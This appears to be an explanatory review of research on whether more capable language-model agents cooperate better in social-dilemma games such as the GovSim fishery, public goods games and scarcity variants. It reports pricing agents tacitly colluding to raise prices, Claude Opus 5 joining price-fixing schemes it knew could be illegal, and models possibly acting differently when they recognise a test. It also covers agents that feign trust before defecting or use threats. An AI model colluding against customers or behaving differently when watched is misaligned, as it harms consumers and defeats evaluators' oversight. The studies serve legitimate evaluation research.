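# Do more capable language-model agents cooperate better, and what does that say about future systems?

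## What the experiments measure and what counts as a trend

Since 2024, researchers have placed groups of AI agents in games where private gain and group benefit conflict, to test whether agents that run on more capable language models cooperate better. The results are mixed. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that only the most powerful models ever kept the fish stock alive in a simulated fishery. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, however, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning often free-ride, taking a share of what others contribute while giving little.

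A language-model agent is a language model prompted to act repeatedly in an environment, usually with a memory of earlier rounds. In a typical experiment, the prompt contains the rules of the game, a record of past moves and a request for the next one. A script reads the move from the model's reply, works out the payoffs and writes the next prompt. The model does not change between rounds, so an agent can adapt only through the text in its prompt. Many experiments use homogeneous groups, in which all the agents run on the same model.

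### The games

The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The standard version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

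A player who defects scores 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but if both players reason this way, each scores 1 when both could have scored 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Larger groups face one in a public goods game, where the experimenter multiplies all contributions and shares them out equally, and in a commons, a resource that renews itself but collapses if the group takes too much.

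Two entirely selfish players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game if it is likely enough to continue. Suppose that another round follows with probability p, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − p) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points once and 1 in every later round, which averages 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well whenever p is one half or more. This is direct reciprocity, in which each player returns help to the one who gave it. It fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so selfish players defect there, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, whereas Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, left it out to block this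 reasoning.

Vallinder and Hughes studied indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those with a reputation for helping others. In their donor game, one agent can give up resources so that another receives twice as much. No two agents meet more than once, so a donor can expect a return only from third parties who learn of the gift. In the standard theory, free-riders cannot displace agents who help only recipients with a good record if qb > c, where c is the amount the donor gives up, b is the amount the recipient gets, and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. Here b = 2c, so donors must know the record more than half the time.

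### Capability and cooperative disposition

A selfish agent that reasons well will thus cooperate in some of these games, and a generous agent that reasons badly will make cooperation fail in others. Capability is how well a model performs tasks in general, which researchers usually judge by size, release date or benchmark scores. Cooperative disposition is how willing a model is to give something up for the group, as distinct from its skill at working out what the group needs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because an agent that cooperates unconditionally is easy to exploit and few people would deploy it.

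Two groups of agents can overfish for different reasons and leave identical catch records. Suppose five agents share a lake of 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tons. They can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If each catches 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, which is less than the 75 needed to repeat the catch. One group might do this because its agents miscalculated the regrowth, and another because each agent knew the limit but wanted the extra fish before the others took them. A more capable model should affect the two groups differently. Better arithmetic would correct the first group's mistake, but the second group would improve only if its agents also looked far enough ahead. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has reason to hold back if it cares about its long-term catch.

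Experimenters can sometimes tell whether a group does badly because its agents won't help each other or because they can't do the work well. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a task in which agents need information from one another and lose nothing by sharing it. Groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reached 39 per cent of the best possible output, and groups running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 31 per cent. When a program answered all requests on the agents' behalf, GPT-5-mini rose to 95 per cent, while Gemini-2.5-Flash reached only 26. When the program made the requests instead, GPT-5-mini fell to 19 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash rose to 86. The GPT-5-mini agents could do the work but withheld help, while the Gemini agents helped but organised their own work badly.

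The opposite error is to mistake incompetence for goodwill. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that current agents are not very strategic, so some apparent cooperation may be a failure to pursue their own goals and could give false reassurance. This is hard to detect when every agent in a group is a copy of the same model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which a group must contribute to avert a shared loss. According to the paper, an agent that weighs the stakes can play the same way among its copies as one that follows a fixed rule. The experimenters therefore grouped models with scripted partners whose behavior made any contribution a waste. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did this.

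Capability may change an agent's dispositions as well as its skill in acting on them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that becomes more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably.

### Four comparisons

"Capability trend" can refer to any of four comparisons.

Researchers may compare models of different sizes within one family, meaning models from one developer that share a name and much of their training. The developer is then the same, and the date and method of training are roughly the same. Piatti and colleagues' fishery experiment allows this comparison for Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

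When a study compares successive generations of a model family, the developer is the same and the price tier often is too. Much else can change, including the training data and the post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent.

Comparing the same model with reasoning off and on, or with less and more reasoning, holds nearly everything else fixed. This makes it the best controlled of the four comparisons, but it varies only one part of capability.

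When researchers compare models from different developers, they hold only the game and the prompt constant. The comparison is evidence about capability only if they also rank the models by an independent measure, such as a benchmark score.

Affonso's data contain all four. The rates below are averages over ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. All the models in the table played against one another and against a range of fixed strategies.

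| Comparison | Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-4.1 Nano and the larger GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.1% and 38.5% |
| Generation (OpenAI) | GPT-4o Mini and the later GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% and 6.3% |
| Generation (Google) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and the later Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% and 56.8% |
| Reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5, off and on | 39.8% and 39.3% |
| Developer | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 6.3% and 56.8% |

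Depending on which of these rows one reads, capability appears to raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Even when studies compare models with and without reasoning, their results differ. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game fell from 96 per cent with no explicit reasoning to 33 per cent with 15 steps of reasoning. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning.

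A difference in set-up can also be mistaken for an effect of capability. Affonso reports cooperation rates of 39.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a budget model, and 71.5 per cent for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6, and suggests that cooperation may grow with model capacity. But Haiku played both other models and fixed strategies, while Opus played only fixed strategies. Opus's opponents cooperated in about 72 per cent of the rounds that preceded its choices, compared with about 50 per cent for Haiku's. Both models mostly reciprocate, so more cooperative opponents alone would raise Opus's rate, although a more cooperative Opus would also draw more cooperation from them. Some of the gap remains when we compare only choices that followed a cooperative move by the opponent, where Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time and Haiku 69 per cent.

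### From a difference to a forecast

A forecast about future agents based on such a table depends on four claims being true together: that the difference is real, that capability causes it, that it holds outside the game, and that it continues beyond the range of models already tested. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have about a 41 per cent chance of being true.

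How well an experiment can distinguish a real difference from chance depends partly on its number of seeds, which are independent runs with their own random draws. Vallinder and Hughes found that groups running on the same model could behave quite differently from one seed to the next. Piatti and colleagues used five seeds for each scenario, while Affonso ran the most advanced models only once for each pairing of game and opponent.

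Causation is harder to establish because developers change capability and post-training together. OpenAI's and Google's small models both became more capable over the generations in the table, but their cooperation rates moved in opposite directions. Affonso found that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation does, and attributed this to differences in training. The data are observational, so they cannot show which part of the training is responsible.

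Tilli gives several reasons to doubt that an agent's behaviour in a game predicts its behaviour outside it. Rewording a game can change what an agent does even when the payoffs stay the same. The classic games probably appear in the training data, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Extending a trend to stronger agents requires some idea of why current ones cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) gives the example of two agents that cooperate with copies of themselves, one out of concern for its group and the other because the copies share its goals. Their scores may match today, but if the copies' interests conflicted, only the first agent should keep cooperating. Tilli adds that the dispositions of current models come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour, which is probably a poor guide to agents that developers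 will train for other purposes.

### Why the forecast matters, and when cooperation does harm

People want to forecast how well future agents will cooperate because agents are starting to buy, sell and negotiate for their users, and will increasingly do so with other agents. If agents cooperate better as they become more capable, developers can rely largely on general progress to produce cooperation. Otherwise, someone has to train agents to cooperate or set up institutions that give them an incentive to, such as the contracts and mediators in *CoopEval*. That work is easier before agents are in wide use.

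More cooperation among agents is not always desirable. Two shops that sell similar goods face a social dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if both keep prices high. Their customers then pay more. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Their play was consistent with direct reciprocity, since they answered low prices with low prices and high prices with high prices. When the experimenters inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's written reasoning, its prices rose further. A 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold with stronger reasoning, using GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

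Prices also depend on how a seller deploys its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they set one price every period and saw the raw record of recent periods, including their rival's prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only periodically updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

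*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, warns that agents can use skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. A recent test by Andon Labs shows why cooperation can be hard to score. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-coordination schemes in a simulated market, although it had recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal. It then broke 11 of these agreements. A simple count of cooperative moves would mark those breaches as failures, even though customers in such a market would probably have welcomed them.

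## The shared fishery: larger models keep the resource alive

Much of the evidence that more capable models cooperate better comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues released in April 2024. In its main scenario, five agents running on the same model fish a shared lake for up to 12 simulated months. The group passes if the fish last all 12.

### How a month works

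The prompt gives each agent the role of a fisherman with a name, such as John or Kate. All five get the same rules, with a worked example of how the fish reproduce. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Each month then follows the same steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch, from 0 to 100 tons.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish ton by ton to randomly chosen agents that still want more.
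3. A simulated mayor announces how much each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. Each agent writes down what it needs to remember from the conversation, for use in later prompts.
5. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and the run ends.

At the sustainable catch of 10 tons a month, each agent gets 120 tons over the year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and everyone finishes with 20.

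Piatti and colleagues wrote two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture of 100 hectares, and each flock eats one hectare of grass a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets pollutes 1 per cent of the water.

Researchers still use and adapt the game. *Theory of Scene* (2026) runs all three scenarios without the discussion. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds scarcity and laws that the agents write themselves.

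### What a selfish agent would do

The prompt gives each fisherman the goal of optimising his income "in the long run over many months" and does not mention the 12-month limit, so the agents cannot reason backwards from a known last month.

If the other four agents each catch 10 tons a month, a selfish fifth agent could ask for 100 tons and get the remaining 60, but then no fish would be left. By catching 10 tons a month instead, it would catch as much in six months, and more after that. If it values each month's catch at a fraction d of the previous month's, catching 10 tons a month forever is worth 10/(1 − d) tons today, which is at least 60 tons when d is 5/6 or more.

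Milder greed also leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the fifth agent catches 11 tons a month and the others carry on as before. The stock at the start of the first six months is then 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, and the sixth month's catch empties the lake. The greedy agent ends the year with about 63 tons when it could have had 120.

Holding back makes sense only if the others do it too. If the other four agents ask for as much as possible, the lake will be empty by the end of the month whatever the fifth does, and a small request only reduces its own share. Emptying the lake at once is therefore an equilibrium, and so is restraint if the agents are patient. Even far-sighted selfish agents have to coordinate on restraint, and in GovSim the agents make their first catch before they have talked.

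*Kant-Q* (2026) gives some idea of how well agents can manage the fishery through patience alone. It tests simple learning programs on a copy of the fishery. The programs use no language and weight each month's catch at 0.9 times the one before. In one setting, the lake survived all 12 months and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each, but they shared the fish unequally and 16 per cent of their monthly catches were too large. A method that learned a single action for all the agents reached the full 120 tons each.

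Agents can thus keep the fish stock from collapsing without caring about one another. GovSim mainly tests whether agents recognize their long-run interest and can coordinate on it, and is a weaker test of whether they are disposed to cooperate.

### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, which makes 15 runs per model. The survival rate is the share of runs that lasted all 12 months. These are the only models that ever got that far:

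| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

Every other model scored zero, including GPT-3.5, the two smaller Claude 3 models, Qwen-72B and all the Llama and Mistral models. Most exhausted the resource in the first month.

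The gap between the top and the bottom of this list is probably too wide to be luck. The order among the top three could be, since they are only one run apart and change places from one scenario to the next. GPT-4o also ranks differently in other games. Five runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experimenters set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, which makes the runs closer to repeats of a single run than to five separate tests.

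Larger models did better in some families but not in others. Within Claude 3, only the largest model, Opus, ever survived. A full simulation cost about $20 with Opus, $4 with Sonnet and $0.30 with Haiku. Qwen had no surviving runs at 72 billion parameters and three at 110 billion. But Llama-3-70B did no better than Llama-3-8B, despite being almost nine times as large. Both emptied the lake, the pasture and the river in the first month of every run. Size made almost no difference within Llama-2 or Mistral either. The Llama and Mistral models may all have been too weak for the game to show any improvement between them.

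The OpenAI models improved from one release to the next, but a newer model isn't necessarily larger. GPT-4 cost about $30 per simulation and kept the shared resource alive in one run, while the later GPT-4o cost $5 and did so in eight.

Even the best models of early 2024 did not reliably apply the same reasoning to a new description of the same problem. GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery alive in every run and the pasture in none, although the two scenarios use identical numbers. Claude 3 Opus did well in the pasture but ruined the river in the first month of all five runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents only have to think about fish, whereas the other scenarios involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

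The survival rate also ignores how much the agents catch. A group that never fished would score 100 per cent. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o agents both kept the fish from dying out in every run, but the GPT-4-turbo agents caught 109 tons each over the year and the GPT-4o agents only 71. GPT-4o had the best overall survival rate, yet its agents wasted about 40 per cent of what the lake could provide.

### Could the weaker models not work it out?

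Piatti and colleagues looked for the cause of the differences by giving the models four short tests, each with 150 generated questions about the same scenarios. The table below gives each test's R², the share of the variation in survival time between models that a straight-line fit to the test scores accounts for.

| What the model had to do | R² |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock if everyone takes a given amount | 0.69 |
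| Find the largest sustainable catch per person, assuming equal catches | 0.76 |
| Find the same limit without being given that assumption | 0.82 |
| Choose its own catch, with no discussion | 0.92 |

The highest correlation, for the test of choosing a catch without discussion, is the least informative because that test is almost the same task as the first month of the game. A model that overfishes in the test will also overfish in the game, whether it is greedy or bad at arithmetic. The two tests on finding the limit come closer to measuring skill alone, and they still predict survival well. But stronger models do better on most tests, so an unrelated test, such as one on French grammar, might also have predicted survival.

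When told to assume equal catches, Llama-3-70B found the sustainable limit at least 97 per cent of the time in every scenario, about as often as Claude 3 Opus. Yet when it had to choose its own catch, it chose a sustainable amount at most 4 per cent of the time. Either the agents did not work out the limit when choosing, or they worked it out and ignored it.

A second experiment helps separate these explanations. The experimenters added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They filled in the correct amount each month. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Across the models they tried, it lengthened survival by about four months on average and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units.

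With the extra sentence, Llama-3-70B went from surviving no runs to surviving all five in both the fishery and the river scenario. In the pasture, it still used up all the grass in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest Claude model, also went from zero to five out of five in the fishery and survived three runs in the pasture, but it lasted only about two months on the river.

Agents that did not care about the future would have had no reason to stop overfishing when they learned the limit. The result therefore suggests that the agents overfished mainly because they lacked skill, if skill includes noticing which calculation to do. It does not show that the moral question persuaded them. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiment with newer small models and found that most of the benefit came from the number in the sentence. Prompts with explicit figures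 consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

An agent that reads a limit of 10 can also answer "10" without understanding regrowth. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) added to the fishery. Its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run without the sentence, but with it they caught exactly 120 tons each in every run, the highest sustainable total. This jump from the worst score to a perfect one looks more like following an instruction than learning to manage a lake.

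### How large does the model have to be?

Curvo and colleagues ran the fishery three times per model and got the same passes and failures as Piatti and colleagues for the models both teams tested. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3, a very large open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, survived every run and caught 119 tons per agent. Two small Qwen2.5 models failed, as did GPT-4o-mini. Age cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's failure, because the version they tested is two months newer than the version of GPT-4o that passed.

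The team also translated the instructions into Japanese, thinking that text from a more collectivist culture might make the agents more cooperative. It made little difference. The fishery lasted 12 months with DeepSeek-V3, 11 with GPT-4o and one with GPT-4o-mini.

Newer small models have since done better. Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could sustain the resource, which contradicts the original finding that only the largest models succeed. The model has 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Llama-3-70B, and its developers trained it on the output of a much larger reasoning model. Silverio et al. attribute the improvement to better model design and training.

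A third replication suggests that reasoning in particular helps. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, confirmed that among the models in the original study, larger ones did better. They also found that models trained for reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied it.

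These results extend the trend that Piatti and colleagues found if capability means skill at reasoning, but contradict it if capability means number of parameters. They can also be reconciled with the finding of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games. A selfish player who reasons correctly contributes nothing in a single round of a public goods game but has good reason to leave fish in the lake.

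### The same sum with rubbish instead of fish

Curvo and colleagues also built a version in which the agents share a house and rubbish piles up. Taking it out uses up an agent's time, and the house becomes unliveable if the pile reaches 100 units. They describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but of the 11 models tested in both versions, three survived every run in the fishery and eight survived every run in the house. Of the other three in the house, Llama-2-7B survived one run in three, while Mistral-7B and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B failed every time.

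Curvo and colleagues compare this with loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that agents in the house sometimes proposed taking turns, which never happened in the fishery. They suggest that the models learned this from text about household chores.

A simpler explanation for stronger models' advantage in the fishery may be that careless answers do harm in that game, a feature that has little to do with cooperation. A fisherman who names a large number without thinking empties the lake, but a housemate who does the same leaves the house cleaner than it needs to be. Llama-2-13B survived every run in the house, yet in the tests by Piatti and colleagues it found the sustainable limit for the lake at most 3 per cent of the time, so it is very unlikely to have succeeded in the house by calculating.

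### What the discussions achieve

Piatti and colleagues tested how much the group chat contributes by removing it for the four models with the best survival rates. The share of individual catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points, but survival time fell by only about a month on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The effect of removing discussion varied by scenario, which the averages don't show. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all 12 months with or without discussion, although nearly a third of GPT-4o's catches were too large without it. Qwen-110B lasted longer without discussion, 10.2 months instead of 6.6, and Claude 3 Opus lasted slightly longer. But without discussion, GPT-4o's survival time on the river dropped from 9.2 months to 2.4, and Claude 3 Opus's in the pasture dropped from 10.2 months to 2.3. The paper's claim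 that communication is critical fits the pasture and the river much better than the fishery.

Most of the talk was practical. About 54 per cent of the messages were negotiation, 45 per cent were information or proposals, and only about 1 per cent contained an excuse or a punishment. GPT-4-turbo sorted the messages into these categories, and a human checker agreed with it on 72 out of 100. Agents that had caught too much usually avoided the subject rather than argue for a larger share.

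Piatti and colleagues tested whether such a group could cope with a member who did not share its aims. They let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer whose prompt described someone who only wanted money, did not care whether any fish were left in future and was willing to break the rules. The survival rate over all three scenarios fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, or from eight surviving runs to five.

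All three lost runs came from the pasture and the river, where no group with a newcomer survived. In the fishery, the groups survived every time. The paper describes a run in which the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. This may be partly because the experimenters added a line about caring for their village and its people to the standard prompt for the original four agents. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a greedier newcomer.

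The newcomer was also an easy opponent, since it gave up its instructions after a conversation. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) describes a harder test in GovSim, with agents that plan their bad behaviour over several turns. They may cooperate at first to build trust before overfishing, or they may use threats. Groups of cooperative agents lasted all 12 months and never overfished, but the uncooperative strategies caused a collapse within one to seven months. Such plans take some skill to carry out, so greater capability could make a hostile agent more dangerous as well as making its neighbours better at managing the lake.

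### Strong and weak models in the same lake

In the experiments above, every agent in a group ran on the same model. Curvo and colleagues mixed strong models, which sustain the fishery when every agent runs on the same one, with GPT-4o-mini, which does not. They ran each combination three times.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12 months |
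| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 months |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 months |

The strong models could persuade the weak one. In one run with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. The DeepSeek-V3 agents asked it why and proposed a limit of 10 tons per person, and it kept to the limit the next month. But the agents first talk only after the first catch, and with three or more GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, too few fish were left by then for persuasion to help.

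In the same conversation, one DeepSeek-V3 agent mistakenly reasoned as if the lake were full, arguing that catches of 10 tons each would leave 50 tons, which would double to 100. The first catch of 60 tons had left only 40, which doubled to 80, so the sustainable catch was now 8 tons each. The group caught 46 tons in the second month, so the stock shrank again, to 68. The DeepSeek-V3 agents saved the lake by later catching less than their agreed limit when the stock ran low.

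The groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents did not recover, although GPT-4-turbo had achieved a perfect 120 tons per agent among its own copies. The GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch in these groups too, so the failure was not simply due to one member refusing to cooperate. A possible explanation is that all five agents caught 10 tons a month after the first month's excess. This would have reduced the stock from 80 tons to 60 and then 20, and emptied the lake in the fourth month, which fits the timing. A limit of 10 tons each works only until someone exceeds it. The agents then need to work out a new limit, which a group of identical agents never has to do if it starts with the right catch.

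## Harder commons: scarcity, self-written laws and changing environments

A fixed catch limit also fails when the lake shrinks. Rehm tested this in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery released in September 2026 in which agents can also starve. The lake works as before, with 12 rounds instead of 12 months, but each of the five agents now needs 7 tons a round, or 35 tons in total. An agent that catches less has to draw on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it leaves the game for good.

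The game has three levels of scarcity:

- At the standard level, the capacity stays at 100 tons. The group can catch 50 tons a round indefinitely.
- At the middle level, the capacity falls to 65 tons and the sustainable catch to 32.5. All five agents can last 12 rounds, but only if they save some of the early surplus.
- At the harshest level, the capacity falls to 56 tons and the sustainable catch to 28, which feeds four agents. Five cannot live off the lake alone.

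Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that last all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Agents whom the others vote out do not count as starved, so a run can succeed with only one agent left.

### Smaller and larger models from the same developer

Rehm tested two models from each of four developers. In every run the agents could talk, and in some they could also pass binding laws. These are the success rates at the standard level, with five runs behind each figure:

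| Smaller and larger model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0% and 60% | 80% and 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini | 80% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B | 60% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 and Large 3 | 60% and 0% | 20% and 0% |

Without laws, the larger model did better in two pairs, equally well in one and worse in one. Five runs are too few to draw general conclusions from these numbers.

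The two models that scored zero failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents took more than the sustainable catch in every round and emptied the lake after 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's lake survived all 12 rounds in every run, but only 1.6 of its five agents survived on average. The group never caught more than 50 tons in a round, so the lake must have refilled to 100 tons each time. Its agents starved despite the full lake because they caught less than 7 tons each. Mistral Large 3 would have scored 100 per cent on the survival rate that Piatti and colleagues used, which measures only whether the fish last.

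Without laws, no model succeeded at the harshest scarcity level, and only Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded at the middle level, in two of five runs. Larger models mostly lasted longer before they failed. At the harshest level, the averages were 8.0 rounds for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2 for Haiku 4.5; 7.0 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 5.8 for GPT-5.4 Nano; and 10.4 for Mistral Large 3 and 5.2 for Mistral Small 4. Qwen was the exception, with 6.6 rounds for the 122B model and 11.6 for Flash.

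### Overfishing without greedy agents

The extreme requests seen in 2024, when a single agent might ask for most of the lake, had almost disappeared in Rehm's runs. GovSim counts a catch as over-use if one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. Over-use never exceeded 1.08 per cent of catches in these runs.

That test is lenient, because five agents could each take 15 tons from a full lake of 100 and all pass. Rehm therefore also counted the rounds in which the group together took too much. Without laws, this happened in 21 per cent of rounds at the standard level, 60 per cent at the middle level and 54 per cent at the harshest.

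The GPT-5.4 Mini runs show how a group can overfish even when no agent takes more than it needs. At the standard level, the model's five agents scored perfectly while catching 35 tons a round, shared equally, which is exactly what they need. If they keep catching 7 tons each after the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, a full lake drops to 42 tons, then 14, then zero. All five runs at the harshest level ended in round 7, with a total catch close to what this pattern would produce. By then, any agent without savings would have died if it had taken less. The group needed to act earlier, by saving fish or reducing the number of agents it had to feed.

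### Laws, reasoning and removal

An agent proposes a law by writing a short program that can cap catches, move savings, set penalties or remove members. The game tests the program on a copy of the current state. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round.

At the standard level, laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although the increase could be due to chance after Rehm's correction for making six such comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, from no successes to four out of five. Haiku wrote its own laws, so it could devise a workable rule, but its agents did not restrain themselves without one.

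At the harshest level, groups with laws succeeded in only one of 40 runs. Agents often proposed removing members but seldom agreed to it. Of 118 proposals whose preview named the agents to be removed, two passed. Rehm then varied when one removal law would take effect. When the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, 8 per cent of voters approved. When the removal would come only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody, 55 per cent approved. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

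Switching on extended reasoning raised the success rate at the harshest level from 2.5 per cent (one run) to 27.5 per cent (11 runs). With reasoning, groups passed 47 of the 156 removal laws they proposed, compared with 5 of 147 without it, and all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, which had never proposed a removal without reasoning, each went from no successes to three in five runs. Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse with reasoning, lasting 2.8 rounds compared with 10.4 without it.

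An agent that votes for its own removal so that the others can eat is making a sacrifice for the group, which may count as cooperation. Reasoning made agents more willing to do this. In a separate test, Rehm gave five models a fixed removal law to vote on, with and without reasoning. When the law removed the voter, reasoning changed 155 votes from no to yes and 44 from yes to no. When it removed someone else, reasoning changed 97 votes to yes and 80 to no. The shift towards yes appeared only when fish were scarce, which suggests that the models' votes depended on what the sacrifice would achieve.

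In the game itself, however, agents were much more willing to sacrifice others. With reasoning on, agents that had written a removal law voted for it 94 per cent of the time when the preview named only other agents, and 39 per cent when it named the law's writer. The groups also removed more members than they had to. GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B account for eight of the 11 successes, and those eight runs ended with an average of 2.4 agents, although a full lake could have fed four. In one of them, all five agents approved a law whose preview showed everyone staying, and two rounds later the law removed four of them.

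The 11 runs are stronger evidence that reasoning helps agents recognise a shortage and act on it than that it makes them more generous, because Rehm's measure scores a voluntary sacrifice and an expulsion the same. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves also depended heavily on the prompt. At the harshest level of the voting test, 34 per cent accepted their own removal. This rose to 91 per cent with a note that included both an appeal to community duty and a promise of reward for sacrifice, and fell to 2.5 per cent with an instruction to put their own survival first.

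Rehm also tried a remedy that removed no one, giving the groups a shared treasury of 100 tons at the start. Again, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members.

### An energy reserve

Reasoning had mixed effects in another scarcity game, in which agents could not vote or talk. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an electricity reserve that refills fastest when half full. They told each agent to keep its own power supply going for as long as possible. An agent could store energy privately, add to the reserve, draw from it or switch off some of its own demand.

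All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the agents needed, and ran it down when the agents' needs exceeded the fastest possible refill. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds, when needs exceeded that refill by 20 per cent. A score of 0 means it never fell below half full, and 1 means it was always empty.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
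|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.455 | 0.102 |
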